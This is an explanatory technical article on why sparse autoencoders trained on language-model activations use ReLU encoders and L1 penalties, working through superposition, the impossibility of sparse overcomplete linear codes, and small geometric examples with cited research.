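# Why sparse autoencoders use ReLU encoders: how they avoid dense copies of the input

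## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of copying

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a list of numbers from the larger network, converts it into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original numbers from the few non-zero entries. Researchers now use sparse autoencoders mostly in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and mostly on language models. They hope each non-zero entry will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic, a language or a closing bracket.

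The new list has more entries than the input has numbers, so an autoencoder could copy the whole input into it. Such a copy would allow perfect reconstruction but explain nothing about the input. The standard design discourages this copying in two ways. The encoder ends in a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and training adds a penalty that favours lists with few nonzero entries.

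### Activation vectors and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of d numbers, called an activation vector, for every token at every layer. Researchers often take this vector from the residual stream, a shared channel that runs through the whole model. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output back. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore expresses the stream at a given layer as the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the components so far. Researchers also commonly take activation vectors from the hidden layer of an MLP, the block that transforms each token's vector separately. The individual numbers in that hidden layer are called neurons.

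Reading these numbers one at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream may be even harder to read this way. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation in the stream singles out its individual axes, so there is no particular reason to expect anything meaningful to line up with them.

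One explanation for the mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, each with its own direction in the d-dimensional space. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network encodes. More than d directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some overlap, and their features interfere slightly with each other. The interference stays manageable as long as few features are present at once. This is plausible, since most tokens are not Korean and most are not part of an HTTP request.

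Superposition is still a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things do not prove it, because Bricken and colleagues found such neurons even in models where only one neuron could be active at a time, which eliminates superposition. The success of a sparse autoencoder does not prove it either, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, dictionary methods can also return interpretable features where there is no superposition.

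If the hypothesis is even roughly right, though, there are more than d features, which rules out many familiar tools. Principal component analysis, for example, returns at most d directions. Researchers instead look for a dictionary, which is a set of m directions chosen so that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates any given activation vector. The dictionary is called overcomplete because m is larger than d, the number of input dimensions.

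### The standard model

The autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained has one layer on each side:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, z is the code computed from it, and x̂ is the reconstruction computed from z. The code is a vector of m numbers called latents. Many papers call them "features", but it helps to keep the terms separate because it takes evidence to show that a given latent matches anything the network itself represents.

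The encoder first subtracts a bias b_dec, which centres the input. The matrix W_enc has m rows and d columns, one row per latent. A latent's pre-activation is the dot product of its row and the centred input, plus its entry in b_enc, and can be positive or negative. The ReLU sets the latent's value to max(0, pre-activation). The decoder matrix W_dec has d rows and m columns, and its columns are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's value, so a latent at zero contributes nothing. It then sums the results and adds b_dec back.

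Training adjusts the two matrices and the two biases to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, in which ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents and the constant λ sets its weight. Researchers actually care about L0, the number of latents that are not zero on a given input. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice in reporting the average L0 over many inputs. L0 is a poor training signal for ordinary gradient descent because a small change in a latent's value nearly always leaves the count unchanged, making the derivative zero, so the loss uses the L1 norm instead.

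The autoencoder could halve its L1 penalty without activating fewer latents by halving every latent and doubling every decoder column, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. To prevent this, researchers usually fix each decoder column at length one. Barez and colleagues give this same reason for the constraint.

### Why reconstruction alone favours copying

Without the ReLU and the penalty, and with b_enc set to zero, the two equations reduce to x̂ = W_dec W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_dec. If W_dec W_enc equals the identity matrix I, then x̂ = x for every input and the error is zero. This identity solution exists whenever m is at least d.

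*Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) observes that an autoencoder whose code is at least as wide as its input can reconstruct perfectly by learning an identity mapping. It adds that when m equals d, any invertible matrix works as a linear encoder, with its inverse as the decoder. There are therefore infinitely many perfect solutions, and a matrix of random numbers is almost certainly one of them, so we can't use reconstruction error alone to distinguish a dictionary of meaningful directions from one of noise.

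A nonlinear encoder does not automatically prevent copying either. Vincent and colleagues used a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is nearly linear around its middle. If the weights are small enough, every unit stays in that nearly linear range, and the autoencoder can copy its input much as a linear one would.

An ordinary autoencoder avoids copying its input by using a code with fewer entries than the input. If the code has m entries and the input has d > m, the product W_dec W_enc cannot be the identity, because m numbers cannot preserve d independent ones. A linear autoencoder trained with squared error keeps the directions along which the data vary most, the same subspace that principal component analysis finds. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in the textbook chapter *Autoencoders*, note that a powerful enough encoder could in theory use a single latent to store a different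 number for each training example. They say this does not happen in practice, and a one-layer encoder has far too little capacity for it. For the shallow networks discussed here, a narrow code therefore prevents copying, and an overcomplete dictionary removes that constraint.

A small example shows what a copy looks like. Let the activation vector be (3, 1, 2), so d is 3, and let the biases be zero. Suppose that the network adds the direction (1, 1, 0) when a text is in French and the direction (1, 0, 1) when it is a question. Give the autoencoder five latents. Three of their decoder columns are the plain axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other two are the French direction and the question direction. (To keep the numbers whole, the columns do not all have length one.) Here are three codes that reproduce the vector with no error, the last of them with a different dictionary:

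| Code | How it rebuilds (3, 1, 2) | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2, 0, 0) | Each of three latents holds one coordinate | 3 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1, 2) | 1 × French + 2 × question | 2 |
| (4, 3, 5, 0, 0) | Three latents hold the pairwise sums of the coordinates, and the decoder solves for the originals | 3 |

The code (3, 1, 2, 0, 0) is the plainest kind of dense copy. Larochelle (2012) describes this case in the lecture slides *Autoencoders*, where each hidden unit copies a different component of the input. The first latent is as hard to interpret as the first coordinate. Both are 3 because French contributed 1 and the question contributed 2, but we can't tell that from the number 3. If the coordinate were the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, the latent would respond to all of those too. The pairwise sums are no easier to interpret, because they mix the same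 three numbers in a way that the decoder can undo. Only the code (0, 0, 0, 1, 2) separates the contributions of French and the question.

Reconstruction gives no reason to prefer it. With the five-column dictionary fixed, the codes that rebuild (3, 1, 2) exactly form a two-dimensional family, since there are five unknowns and three equations. In general the family has m − d dimensions, provided the dictionary spans the input space. Bricken and colleagues compare the task to inverting a very rectangular matrix and argue that only the assumption of sparsity makes it possible. A wider dictionary, which superposition seems to call for, increases the ambiguity.

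### Where the method comes from

The idea of describing a signal with a few elements of an oversized dictionary is much older than language models. Barez and colleagues trace it to neuroscientists who suspected that the brain represents its inputs sparsely. In landmark work from 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned dictionary elements from natural images and found that they resembled the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Classical sparse coding searches for the best code separately for every input, which takes a lot of computation when there are billions of inputs. An autoencoder replaces the search with a single pass through an encoder.

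Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues built sparse autoencoders in 2007 and 2008. Ng (2011) taught the method to Stanford students in the lecture notes *Sparse autoencoder*, after researchers had long designed input features by hand. By then, Vincent and colleagues were treating a sparse overcomplete code as an alternative form of compression, in which many entries are zero instead of the code having fewer entries. The effective length of such a code can also vary, with more active latents for a complicated input than for a simple one.

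The use of sparse autoencoders on language models grew out of work on superposition. In the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Sharkey and colleagues at the company Conjecture built artificial activation vectors from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions and only a few active at a time. They trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty on these vectors and compared its dictionary with the known directions. The two matched closely over a fairly wide range of penalties. This surprised them, because they had thought it quite possible that the autoencoder would reconstruct the vectors well but recover the wrong directions, as it did when the penalty was too weak. Their results on a small language model looked different enough from the artificial case that they asked for more experiments before drawing conclusions. The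 true directions in a real model are unknown, so the dictionary can't be checked against them.

In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and MLPs of small language models from the Pythia family. Within weeks, Bricken and colleagues published similar work on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents and were trained on 8 billion activation vectors. They had tried several classical dictionary methods and chose the autoencoder, even though they considered it weak, partly because it scaled to large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features from the activations that the model itself cannot access, whereas a linear map followed by a ReLU is about as powerful as the model's own layers.

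The method is still used at scale. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides 14 groups of sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen language models, with one autoencoder per layer and dictionaries 16 to 64 times as wide as the activation vector. These autoencoders replace the L1 penalty with a rule that keeps only the 50 or 100 largest latents. In the smallest of the seven models, d is 2,048, so a plain coordinate-by-coordinate copy would need about 2,048 active latents, twenty to forty times as many as the rule allows.

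### Exact zeros, and a reason to use them

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville credit a 2011 paper by Xavier Glorot and colleagues with a way to get actual zeros in a sparse autoencoder's code, rather than just small numbers. The method uses rectified linear units (ReLUs) to produce the code. They add that something must also push the values towards zero, such as a penalty on absolute values, and that this gives indirect control over the number of zeros.

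The ReLU and the L1 penalty are easy to conflate because the standard model has both. The ReLU is part of the encoder, where it makes exact zeros possible and lets the set of active latents change from one input to the next. The L1 penalty is part of the training objective and favors zeros by penalizing active latents. An autoencoder can have either one without the other, and it fails in quite different ways depending on which is missing.

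## Why a linear encoder cannot give a sparse overcomplete code

Suppose we remove the ReLU from the standard model and keep everything else, including the L1 penalty. Each latent then equals its pre-activation, w·x + b, where w is its encoder row and the constant b includes the centring bias. The identity solution is available again. The penalty might still steer training towards a better solution, but only if some linear encoder gives a sparse overcomplete code. For nearly all data none does, and we can prove this with elementary linear algebra.

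### A linear latent is almost never zero

If its encoder row w is non-zero, the latent w·x + b is zero only on the hyperplane w·x = −b. In d dimensions, a hyperplane is a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. It has no volume, so if the inputs come from a continuous distribution, one that spreads its probability over the volume of the space, an input has zero chance of landing on it. An encoder with m latents has at most m of these hyperplanes, which together still have no volume. So for almost every input, every latent with a non-zero row is active. *The Distributions of Hilbert Space Frame Vectors and Frame Coefficients* (Brewster, Casazza and colleagues, 2015) gives the version without biases, in which a vector that avoids all the hyperplanes has no zero coefficients.

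Even on a finite training set, a linear latent can be exactly zero on only a few points, unless the points have some special arrangement. Its hyperplane can pass through any d points we choose, but it then misses all the others. With a billion activation vectors of 768 numbers each, the latent could be exactly zero on at most 768 of them.

The need to reconstruct the input then sets a minimum for L0. A linear encoder with only k non-zero rows is equivalent to the narrow one described earlier. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis (2015) explain in *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* that its error cannot be lower than that of principal component analysis with k components. ("Sparse" in the title refers to the encoder's weights, not the code.) Data that vary in all d directions therefore need at least d non-zero rows for exact reconstruction. Those rows are all active on almost every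 input, so L0 is at least d and the code is a dense copy of the input.

If we accept some reconstruction error, we can keep only k rows of the encoder, which lowers L0 to k. The reconstruction is then at best as good as principal component analysis with k components. The same k latents are active on every input, whether it is Korean text or an HTTP request, except for inputs that lie on a hyperplane where one of those latents is exactly zero.

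### The most zeros one input can have

Some inputs do lie on the hyperplanes, but a nonzero input can make at most d − 1 latents zero if the biases are zero and the encoder rows are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. An input that made d latents zero would be orthogonal to d linearly independent vectors. Those vectors span the whole space, so the input would have to be the zero vector. Every nonzero input therefore leaves at least m − d + 1 latents active.

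The smallest GPT-2 model has width d = 768, so a dictionary 32 times as wide has m = 24,576 latents. At least 23,809 of them, or about 97%, are active. Few inputs reach this minimum, because a given set of 767 latents is zero only for inputs on a single line through the origin.

Peleg and Elad (2012), in *Performance Guarantees of the Thresholding Algorithm for the Co-Sparse Analysis Model*, give the same count with the same proof. Nam, Davies and colleagues (2011), in *The Cosparse Analysis Model and Algorithms*, give a slightly weaker one, m − d. According to *Democratic Representations* (2014), a matrix whose entries are independent continuous random variables is in general position with probability one, although checking this for a particular matrix is hard in general. A randomly initialised encoder therefore usually starts in general position, but training could move its rows out of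 it.

The extra latents of a linear encoder add no information about the input. *Full Spark Frames* (2011) notes that when the encoder's rows are in general position, any d of the coefficients determine a d-dimensional input. In that case, we could keep any 768 of the 24,576 latents and still recover the 768-dimensional activation vector exactly, using a suitable new decoder.

Some arrangements of rows activate far fewer latents on selected inputs. Brewster and colleagues give the example of rows made from several copies of one set of d perpendicular axes. With 32 copies of 768 axes, an input that lies exactly along one axis activates only 32 of the 24,576 latents. They also prove that m/d, which is 32 here, is the fewest latents a nonzero input can activate when the rows have unit length and cover all directions evenly. But those 32 latents are identical, and an input with a nonzero component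 along every axis still activates all 24,576.

### When a linear code can be sparse

A linear code can be sparse if the data lie on the hyperplanes. Peleg and Elad tested one such case with an encoder that maps images of 3 × 3 pixels to 18 latents, each the difference between two neighbouring pixels. A latent is zero whenever its two pixels are equal. For the restricted family of images they studied, between 8 and 14 of the 18 latents were zero, even though the input has only nine dimensions.

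The exception that matters most for interpretability is data that are sparse in a basis of at most d directions. The earlier example of a French question is a case of this: (3, 1, 2) was 1 × French, (1, 1, 0), plus 2 × question, (1, 0, 1). Add (0, 1, 1) as a third direction to complete the basis, and use these three linear latents:

- (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)/2, which reads off French
- (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)/2, which reads off question
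- (−x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2, which reads off the third direction

Without a ReLU, they turn (3, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 0) and set the third latent to zero for every vector made only of French and question. In general, as Nam and colleagues note, a square, invertible dictionary needs only its inverse as an encoder. If a network had no more features than dimensions, and the feature directions were linearly independent, a linear encoder could in principle separate all the features.

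This exception does not hold under superposition. Suppose there are m > d features, with directions in general position, and only one is present at a time, at varying strength. These inputs lie on m separate lines and do not fill the space, so the hyperplane argument does not apply directly, but the counting argument still does, with rows and features exchanged. A linear latent is zero on a feature only if its row is orthogonal to the feature's direction (and its bias is zero), and a non-zero row can be orthogonal to at most d − 1 of the directions. Each latent is therefore active for at least m − d + 1 features.

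With 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, every linear latent would respond to at least 23,809 features, far more than the mixed neurons that superposition is meant to explain. Exact reconstruction needs at least 768 such latents, so if all features are equally common, the average L0 is at least 768 × 23,809 / 24,576, or about 744, compared with 1 for the ideal code.

### What an L1 penalty does to a linear encoder

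These limits hold for any choice of weights, so no training penalty can remove them, though an L1 penalty can still favor some copies over others. Suppose that m equals d and the data have been whitened, meaning transformed so that the coordinates have zero mean, equal variance and no correlation. Every rotation of the data then allows perfect reconstruction and gives a code with the same average sum of squares, but the average sum of absolute values depends on the rotation. It is lowest when most values in the code are small and a few are large.

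Looking for such a rotation is a form of independent component analysis (ICA), which uses a linear transformation to make the outputs as statistically independent as possible. In practice, this often means making the output distributions far from Gaussian, and *σ-PCA* (2023) explains that maximising sparsity is one way to do this. If the whitened data are already Gaussian, every rotation has the same average L1, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them.

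In *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, Le, Karpenko and colleagues connected ICA to a linear autoencoder with encoder W, decoder Wᵀ and a smooth version of the L1 penalty. They proved that on whitened data, the autoencoder's reconstruction error is equivalent to a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. If the number of features m is at most the input dimension d and the weight on reconstruction grows without limit, the method becomes ordinary ICA.

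Their method also works with m larger than d. They trained dictionaries up to six times overcomplete on small image patches, and highly overcomplete features learned this way classified images well, with 52.9% accuracy on STL-10. So an L1 penalty on a linear encoder can find useful directions. But the codes are sparse only in the sense that many values are small. Rounding those values to zero would make the codes strictly sparse, but that rounding is a nonlinear activation function.

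When reconstruction is exact in this model, WᵀW equals the identity. The code Wx then has the same norm as x, and the angle between two codes is the same as the angle between their inputs. The code is therefore a rotated copy of the input in a larger space.

The penalty can also shrink some rows of an overcomplete encoder to zero, because d rows are enough for reconstruction. Le and colleagues point this out, and they constrained the size of the rows to prevent it. Without such a constraint, an autoencoder with 24,576 latents could end up with 768 working ones. L0 would fall a great deal, but only to d, and the dictionary would no longer be overcomplete.

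### Three features in a plane

The smallest case of superposition has three features in two dimensions. Let their directions be unit vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ at 120° to one another, and suppose exactly one feature is present at a time, with strength 1. The dot product of any two different vectors is −1/2, and the three vectors add up to zero.

With the three vectors as the dictionary and no biases for now, an exact linear encoder has the rows (2/3)v₁, (2/3)v₂ and (2/3)v₃. For the input v₁ it gives the code (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which reconstructs v₁ exactly. All three latents are active, and the L1 norm is 4/3.

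Since the vectors sum to zero, we can add the same number t to all three latents without changing the reconstruction. For v₁, adding 1/3 gives (1, 0, 0), the code we want. We also want t = 1/3 for v₂ and v₃. But in a linear encoder, t has to be a linear function of the input. The three inputs sum to zero, so the three values of t must also sum to zero, which means they can't all be 1/3.

We could instead use only v₁ and v₂. Those two inputs then each have a code with a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, but v₃ is encoded as −v₁ − v₂, with an L1 norm of 2, so the average over the three inputs is again 4/3. No exact linear code with these decoder columns and no biases has a lower average. The L1 norm of each input's code is at least 4/3 − t, where t is the amount by which every entry exceeds that of the minimum-L2-norm code, and t averages zero over the three inputs.

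If the encoder ends in a ReLU and its rows are v₁, v₂ and v₃, the input v₁ gives pre-activations (1, −1/2, −1/2), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0). The reconstruction is exact, and the code's L1 norm is 1, the minimum needed to reconstruct a unit vector from unit-length decoder columns.

| Encoder | Dictionary | Code for v₁ | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | v₁, v₂, v₃ | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | 3 | 1.33 |
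| Linear | v₁, v₂ | (1, 0) | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Linear | Three vectors, each at right angles to one feature | (0, −0.58, 0.58) | 2 | 1.15 |
| ReLU | v₁, v₂, v₃ | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

In the third row of the table, training can choose the dictionary too. Rotating all three columns by 90° lowers the average L1 to 2/√3, about 1.15, which is the minimum for an exact linear code with unit-length columns and no biases. Every column is then 30° away from the nearest feature, and every latent is active for two of the three features. Minimising L1 with a linear encoder therefore leads away from the true dictionary, whereas with the ReLU the true dictionary reaches the lowest possible L1.

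Adding biases can make the linear encoder's code sparse here, but only because the strength is always 1. A bias of 1/3 on every latent supplies the missing t and gives (1, 0, 0). If v₁ appears at strength 2, the same encoder gives (5/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is dense again, whereas the ReLU encoder gives (2, 0, 0). Even at fixed strengths, adding biases works for at most d + 1 features.

Lewicki and Sejnowski's *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* compares two exact codes for the same point in two-dimensional data with three main axes. The code with the smallest sum of squares is a linear function of the input. The code with the smallest L1 norm uses only a subset of the axes, and in general no linear map can compute it. On a 64-sample segment of speech, with a dictionary of 128 vectors, the linear code also needed far more significant coefficients than the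 code with the smallest L1 norm.

In the three-vector example, the code with the smallest sum of squares is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, describe such codes as "not sparsity preserving". They built a signal from a single dictionary element, and the linear code for it used many. This happens because dictionary elements overlap, and any element with a non-zero dot product with the signal usually gets a non-zero coefficient. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) applies the same reasoning to the visual cortex. A sparse code uses only the elements needed to represent an input, so its response cannot be purely linear. This could explain the weak nonlinearities physiologists observe in some visual cells.

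The ReLU's success in the plane also depends on only one feature being present at a time. If v₁ and v₂ are both present at strength 1, the pre-activations are (1/2, 1/2, −1). After the ReLU, the right two latents are active, but each has half the correct value, so the reconstruction is half the input. The pre-activations still vary in only two dimensions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) uses this kind of restriction to prove that one-pass encoders like this one cannot always find the best sparse code.

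## What the ReLU and its bias do to each latent

Let u = x − b_dec be the centred input, w a latent's encoder row and b its entry in b_enc. Without a ReLU, the latent is zero only on the hyperplane w·u = −b, but the ReLU also makes it zero everywhere on the side where w·u < −b.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the inputs that activate such a latent as an open half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, excluding the boundary itself. The latent is zero on the other side, which also has volume, so zeros become common. The exception is a latent whose row is all zeros, which is either always active or never active.

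In the GPT-2 example with zero biases, a ReLU encoder sets 12,288 of the 24,576 latents to zero on average, if the centred inputs are as likely to point in any direction as in its opposite. The linear encoder sets at most 767 to zero. The ReLU encoder still leaves an average of 12,288 latents active, which is sixteen times d.

### Moving the boundary

A negative bias moves the boundary away from the centre of the data by |b|/‖w‖, in the direction of w. The latent is then active only if w·u is greater than |b|. This dot product is small when u is short or points in a rather different direction from w, so the bias zeroes both kinds of weak match.

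Even a moderate bias removes most of the activity. Suppose the inputs are whitened and Gaussian and the encoder rows have length one. Each pre-activation is then Gaussian with mean b and variance 1, which gives these averages for 24,576 latents:

| Bias | Share of inputs that activate a latent | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12,288 |
| −1 | 16% | 3,899 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 559 |
| −3 | 0.13% | 33 |

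Gaussian data has no features, so a low L0 is not evidence that the latents mean anything. The code with 33 active latents would also reconstruct this data badly, because the data varies equally in all 768 dimensions.

The bias has a side effect on the latents that stay active. Their values are w·u − |b|, so the ReLU with a negative bias is a one-sided soft threshold: it zeroes small values and subtracts a constant from the rest. A longer encoder row can make up for the subtraction, but only at one strength of the feature. (The L1 penalty causes an underestimate of its own, called shrinkage.)

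Being active only on a half-space also limits which inputs a latent can pick out. Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU latent can separate a set of inputs from all the others only if the set's convex hull (the smallest convex region containing it) does not meet the closed convex hull of the others. Consider a feature direction v that appears at strength 0, 1 or 2. Any half-space that contains v also contains 0 or 2v, so no single latent can be active only at medium strength. Two latents could identify medium strength by both being active, if one is active above strength 0.5 and the other, pointing the opposite way with a positive bias, is active below 1.5. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, conclude that anyone who wants each ReLU latent to match one concept assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. They cite features that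 depend on magnitude as evidence that this assumption sometimes fails.

### A different linear map for each support

Among inputs with the same support S, the ReLU does nothing except keep the latents in S and drop the others. If c_i is the decoder column of latent i, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b_dec + Σ (w_i·u + b_i) c_i, summed over the latents in S.

While the set of active latents (the support) stays fixed, the autoencoder's output is a linear map of the input plus a constant. The map's matrix is the sum of c_i w_iᵀ over the active latents, where w_i is a latent's encoder vector and c_i is its decoder vector, so it changes whenever the support changes. Hindupur and colleagues show that the inputs sharing a support fill a convex region with flat faces, because the region is the intersection of one half-space per latent. These regions are cones that meet at the centre if all the biases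 are zero, but non-zero biases allow them to have corners anywhere.

When an input crosses a face, one latent normally becomes active or inactive, which adds or removes one term of the sum. The reconstruction does not jump, because that latent's value is zero at the face.

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) counts up to 2^m regions for m latents, one for each possible set of active latents. When m is larger than the input dimension d, the actual number is lower because m hyperplanes can't divide a d-dimensional space into that many pieces, but it is still very large.

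With a ReLU, W_dec W_enc = I no longer guarantees that the autoencoder copies its input, because the full product includes inactive latents. To copy every input, the matrix for each region must equal the identity using only the latents active there. Budd and colleagues note that the map in a region has rank |S|, the number of active latents (or d, if |S| is larger). The autoencoder therefore cannot copy the whole of a region where fewer than d latents are active, because its reconstructions there lie in a flat set with at most |S| dimensions. It can still exactly reconstruct inputs that themselves lie in such a set, as combinations of a few features do.

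Copying is still possible with a ReLU, but the weights must satisfy the identity condition in each region. Some weights do so in every region at once, with at least d latents active in each.

A sparse autoencoder also uses the same row and column for a latent in every region where that latent is active. This gives up some accuracy, but it makes it at least possible for a latent to mean the same thing across many regions. Budd and colleagues work out the most accurate autoencoder that can use a different linear map in each region. It centres each region separately and runs principal component analysis inside it. The third entry of its code in one region is therefore unrelated to the third entry in another, so there would be little point in naming that entry.

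### Five features in a plane

In a small example, five unit vectors v₁ to v₅ are spaced 72° apart in the plane and serve as both the encoder rows and the decoder columns. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of 0.309, and the other pairs have a dot product of −0.809. The input v₁ therefore gives the pre-activations (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309).

A ReLU without a bias turns these into (1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309). Three latents are active, although the plane has only two dimensions. The earlier example with three vectors needed no bias because the dot products between different vectors were all negative. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can have no positive dot products with one another, so in a larger dictionary that uses the feature directions as encoder rows, some features will activate other features' latents unless a bias prevents it.

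Here the bias has to cancel an overlap of 0.309, which it does when the encoder rows are scaled by 1.447 and every bias is −0.447. The latents for v₁'s neighbours get 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0, and the latent for v₁ gets 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The code is exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

All three encoders in this table reconstruct v₁ exactly, once we scale the rows of the first two to suit:

| Encoder | Code for v₁ | L0 | L1 |
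|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, rows 0.4vᵢ | (0.40, 0.12, −0.32, −0.32, 0.12) | 5 | 1.29 |
| ReLU, rows 0.84vᵢ, no bias | (0.84, 0.26, 0, 0, 0.26) | 3 | 1.36 |
| ReLU, rows 1.447vᵢ, bias −0.447 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Adding a ReLU to the linear encoder breaks its copy of the input. Without the ReLU, W_dec W_enc = I, so every point in the plane is reconstructed exactly. If we add a ReLU and keep the same weights, then for the input v₁ the ReLU sets the two negative latents to zero, and the reconstruction is only 0.476v₁.

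With the bias, the five boundaries divide the plane into 16 regions. No latent is active in a small pentagon in the middle. One latent is active in each of the five triangles around it, which together with the pentagon make a star. In the ten outer regions, two or three neighbouring latents are active. The vector v₁ sits exactly on a tip of the star, so the encoder gives the ideal code only just, and other inputs do less well:

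| Input | Code from the biased ReLU encoder | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | v₁ |
| 0.5v₁ | (0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.28v₁ |
| 2v₁ | (2.45, 0.45, 0, 0, 0.45) | 2.72v₁ |
| v₁ + v₂ | (1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0) | 1.447(v₁ + v₂) |
| v₁ + v₃ | (0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) | 0.45v₂ |

When two neighbouring features are present together, the right two latents are active, but both equal 1.447 instead of 1. Each latent gets 1.447 from its own feature and 0.447 from its neighbour, and the bias subtracts only 0.447. The squared error is a fifth of the input's squared length. This error comes from interference, because we chose a fixed bias for features that appear alone, and it doesn't cancel what a second feature adds to the pre-activation.

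The input v₁ + v₃ equals 0.618v₂, so no encoder could distinguish v₁ and v₃ being active together from v₂ being weakly active. This encoder represents the input as v₂ alone, which is the sparser explanation, but gives it an activation below 0.618.

Even when a feature appears alone, its strength affects which latents activate. With rows of length one and a bias of −β, a feature activates its own latent if its strength is above β, and its neighbours' latents if 0.309 times its strength is above β. The support is therefore correct only for strengths between β and about 3.24β. Larger overlaps would narrow this range.

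### Which activation functions favour sparse codes

*Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) studies the conditions under which training makes latents inactive on most inputs. The analysis assumes whitened data and treats the reconstruction errors as Gaussian noise.

Without a bias, a latent's pre-activation averages zero over the data, whatever its weights. The latent can still be inactive on most inputs, but the few that activate it must then have large pre-activations to balance the rest. Limits on the length of the encoder row restrict how large those can be, and therefore how sparse the latent can be. A negative bias lowers the average, so the latent can be inactive on most inputs without such large pre-activations on the others.

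Training lowers the average pre-activation if the penalty grows with the bias steeply enough to outweigh the effect of the reconstruction error. Arpit and colleagues prove that penalties that increase with each latent's average value can do this. The L1 penalty on a ReLU code is one such penalty, since the latents are never negative. Its gradient with respect to a latent's bias is λ times the share of inputs that activate the latent, so it is largest for the latents that are active most often.

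A low pre-activation produces an inactive latent only if the activation function turns it into something close to zero. Arpit and colleagues call this negative saturation at zero. It separates the common activation functions as follows, where a is the pre-activation:

| Activation function | Value at a = −5 | Saturates at zero? | Exact zeros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, max(0, a) | 0 | Yes | Yes, for all a ≤ 0 |
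| Softplus, log(1 + eᵃ) | 0.0067 | Yes | No |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) | 0.0067 | Yes | No |
| Tanh | −0.9999 | No, it approaches −1 | Only at a = 0 |
| Maxout, the largest of several linear functions | −5, if that is the largest | No | Only by coincidence |

With tanh, pushing the pre-activation down makes the latent strongly negative, so its magnitude is near its maximum instead of zero. Maxout has no floor at zero. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee sparsity for either function.

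Softplus and sigmoid satisfy the theory only if we count small values as inactive. Arpit and colleagues counted a softplus or sigmoid latent as active when it was above 0.1, but could use a threshold of zero for the ReLU. This difference matters for copying because softplus and sigmoid are strictly increasing, so even a value of 0.0067 determines the pre-activation exactly. A code full of tiny values can therefore copy the input as completely as a linear code can, and a decoder with large enough weights could use it. When a ReLU latent is zero, we can tell only which side of its boundary the input is on.

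Arpit and colleagues trained autoencoders with 1,000 latents on handwritten digits and small patches of colour photographs, including contractive autoencoders, which penalise the code's sensitivity to small changes in the input. With ReLU latents and encoder rows of fixed length, strengthening this penalty left the share of active latents unchanged. With sigmoid latents, the codes became steadily sparser as the penalty grew. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, and a slight change in the bias almost never switches it. The penalty therefore has no gradient on the bias, and a ReLU code needs one to become much sparser.

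Fixing the length of the rows also helped lower the active share. In denoising autoencoders, which reconstruct clean inputs from noisy ones, the active share of ReLU latents with fixed-length rows fell to about 5% before the number of dead latents (those that no input activates) began to rise. Without fixed lengths, the active share did not fall below 10%.

### When a ReLU layer finds the right support

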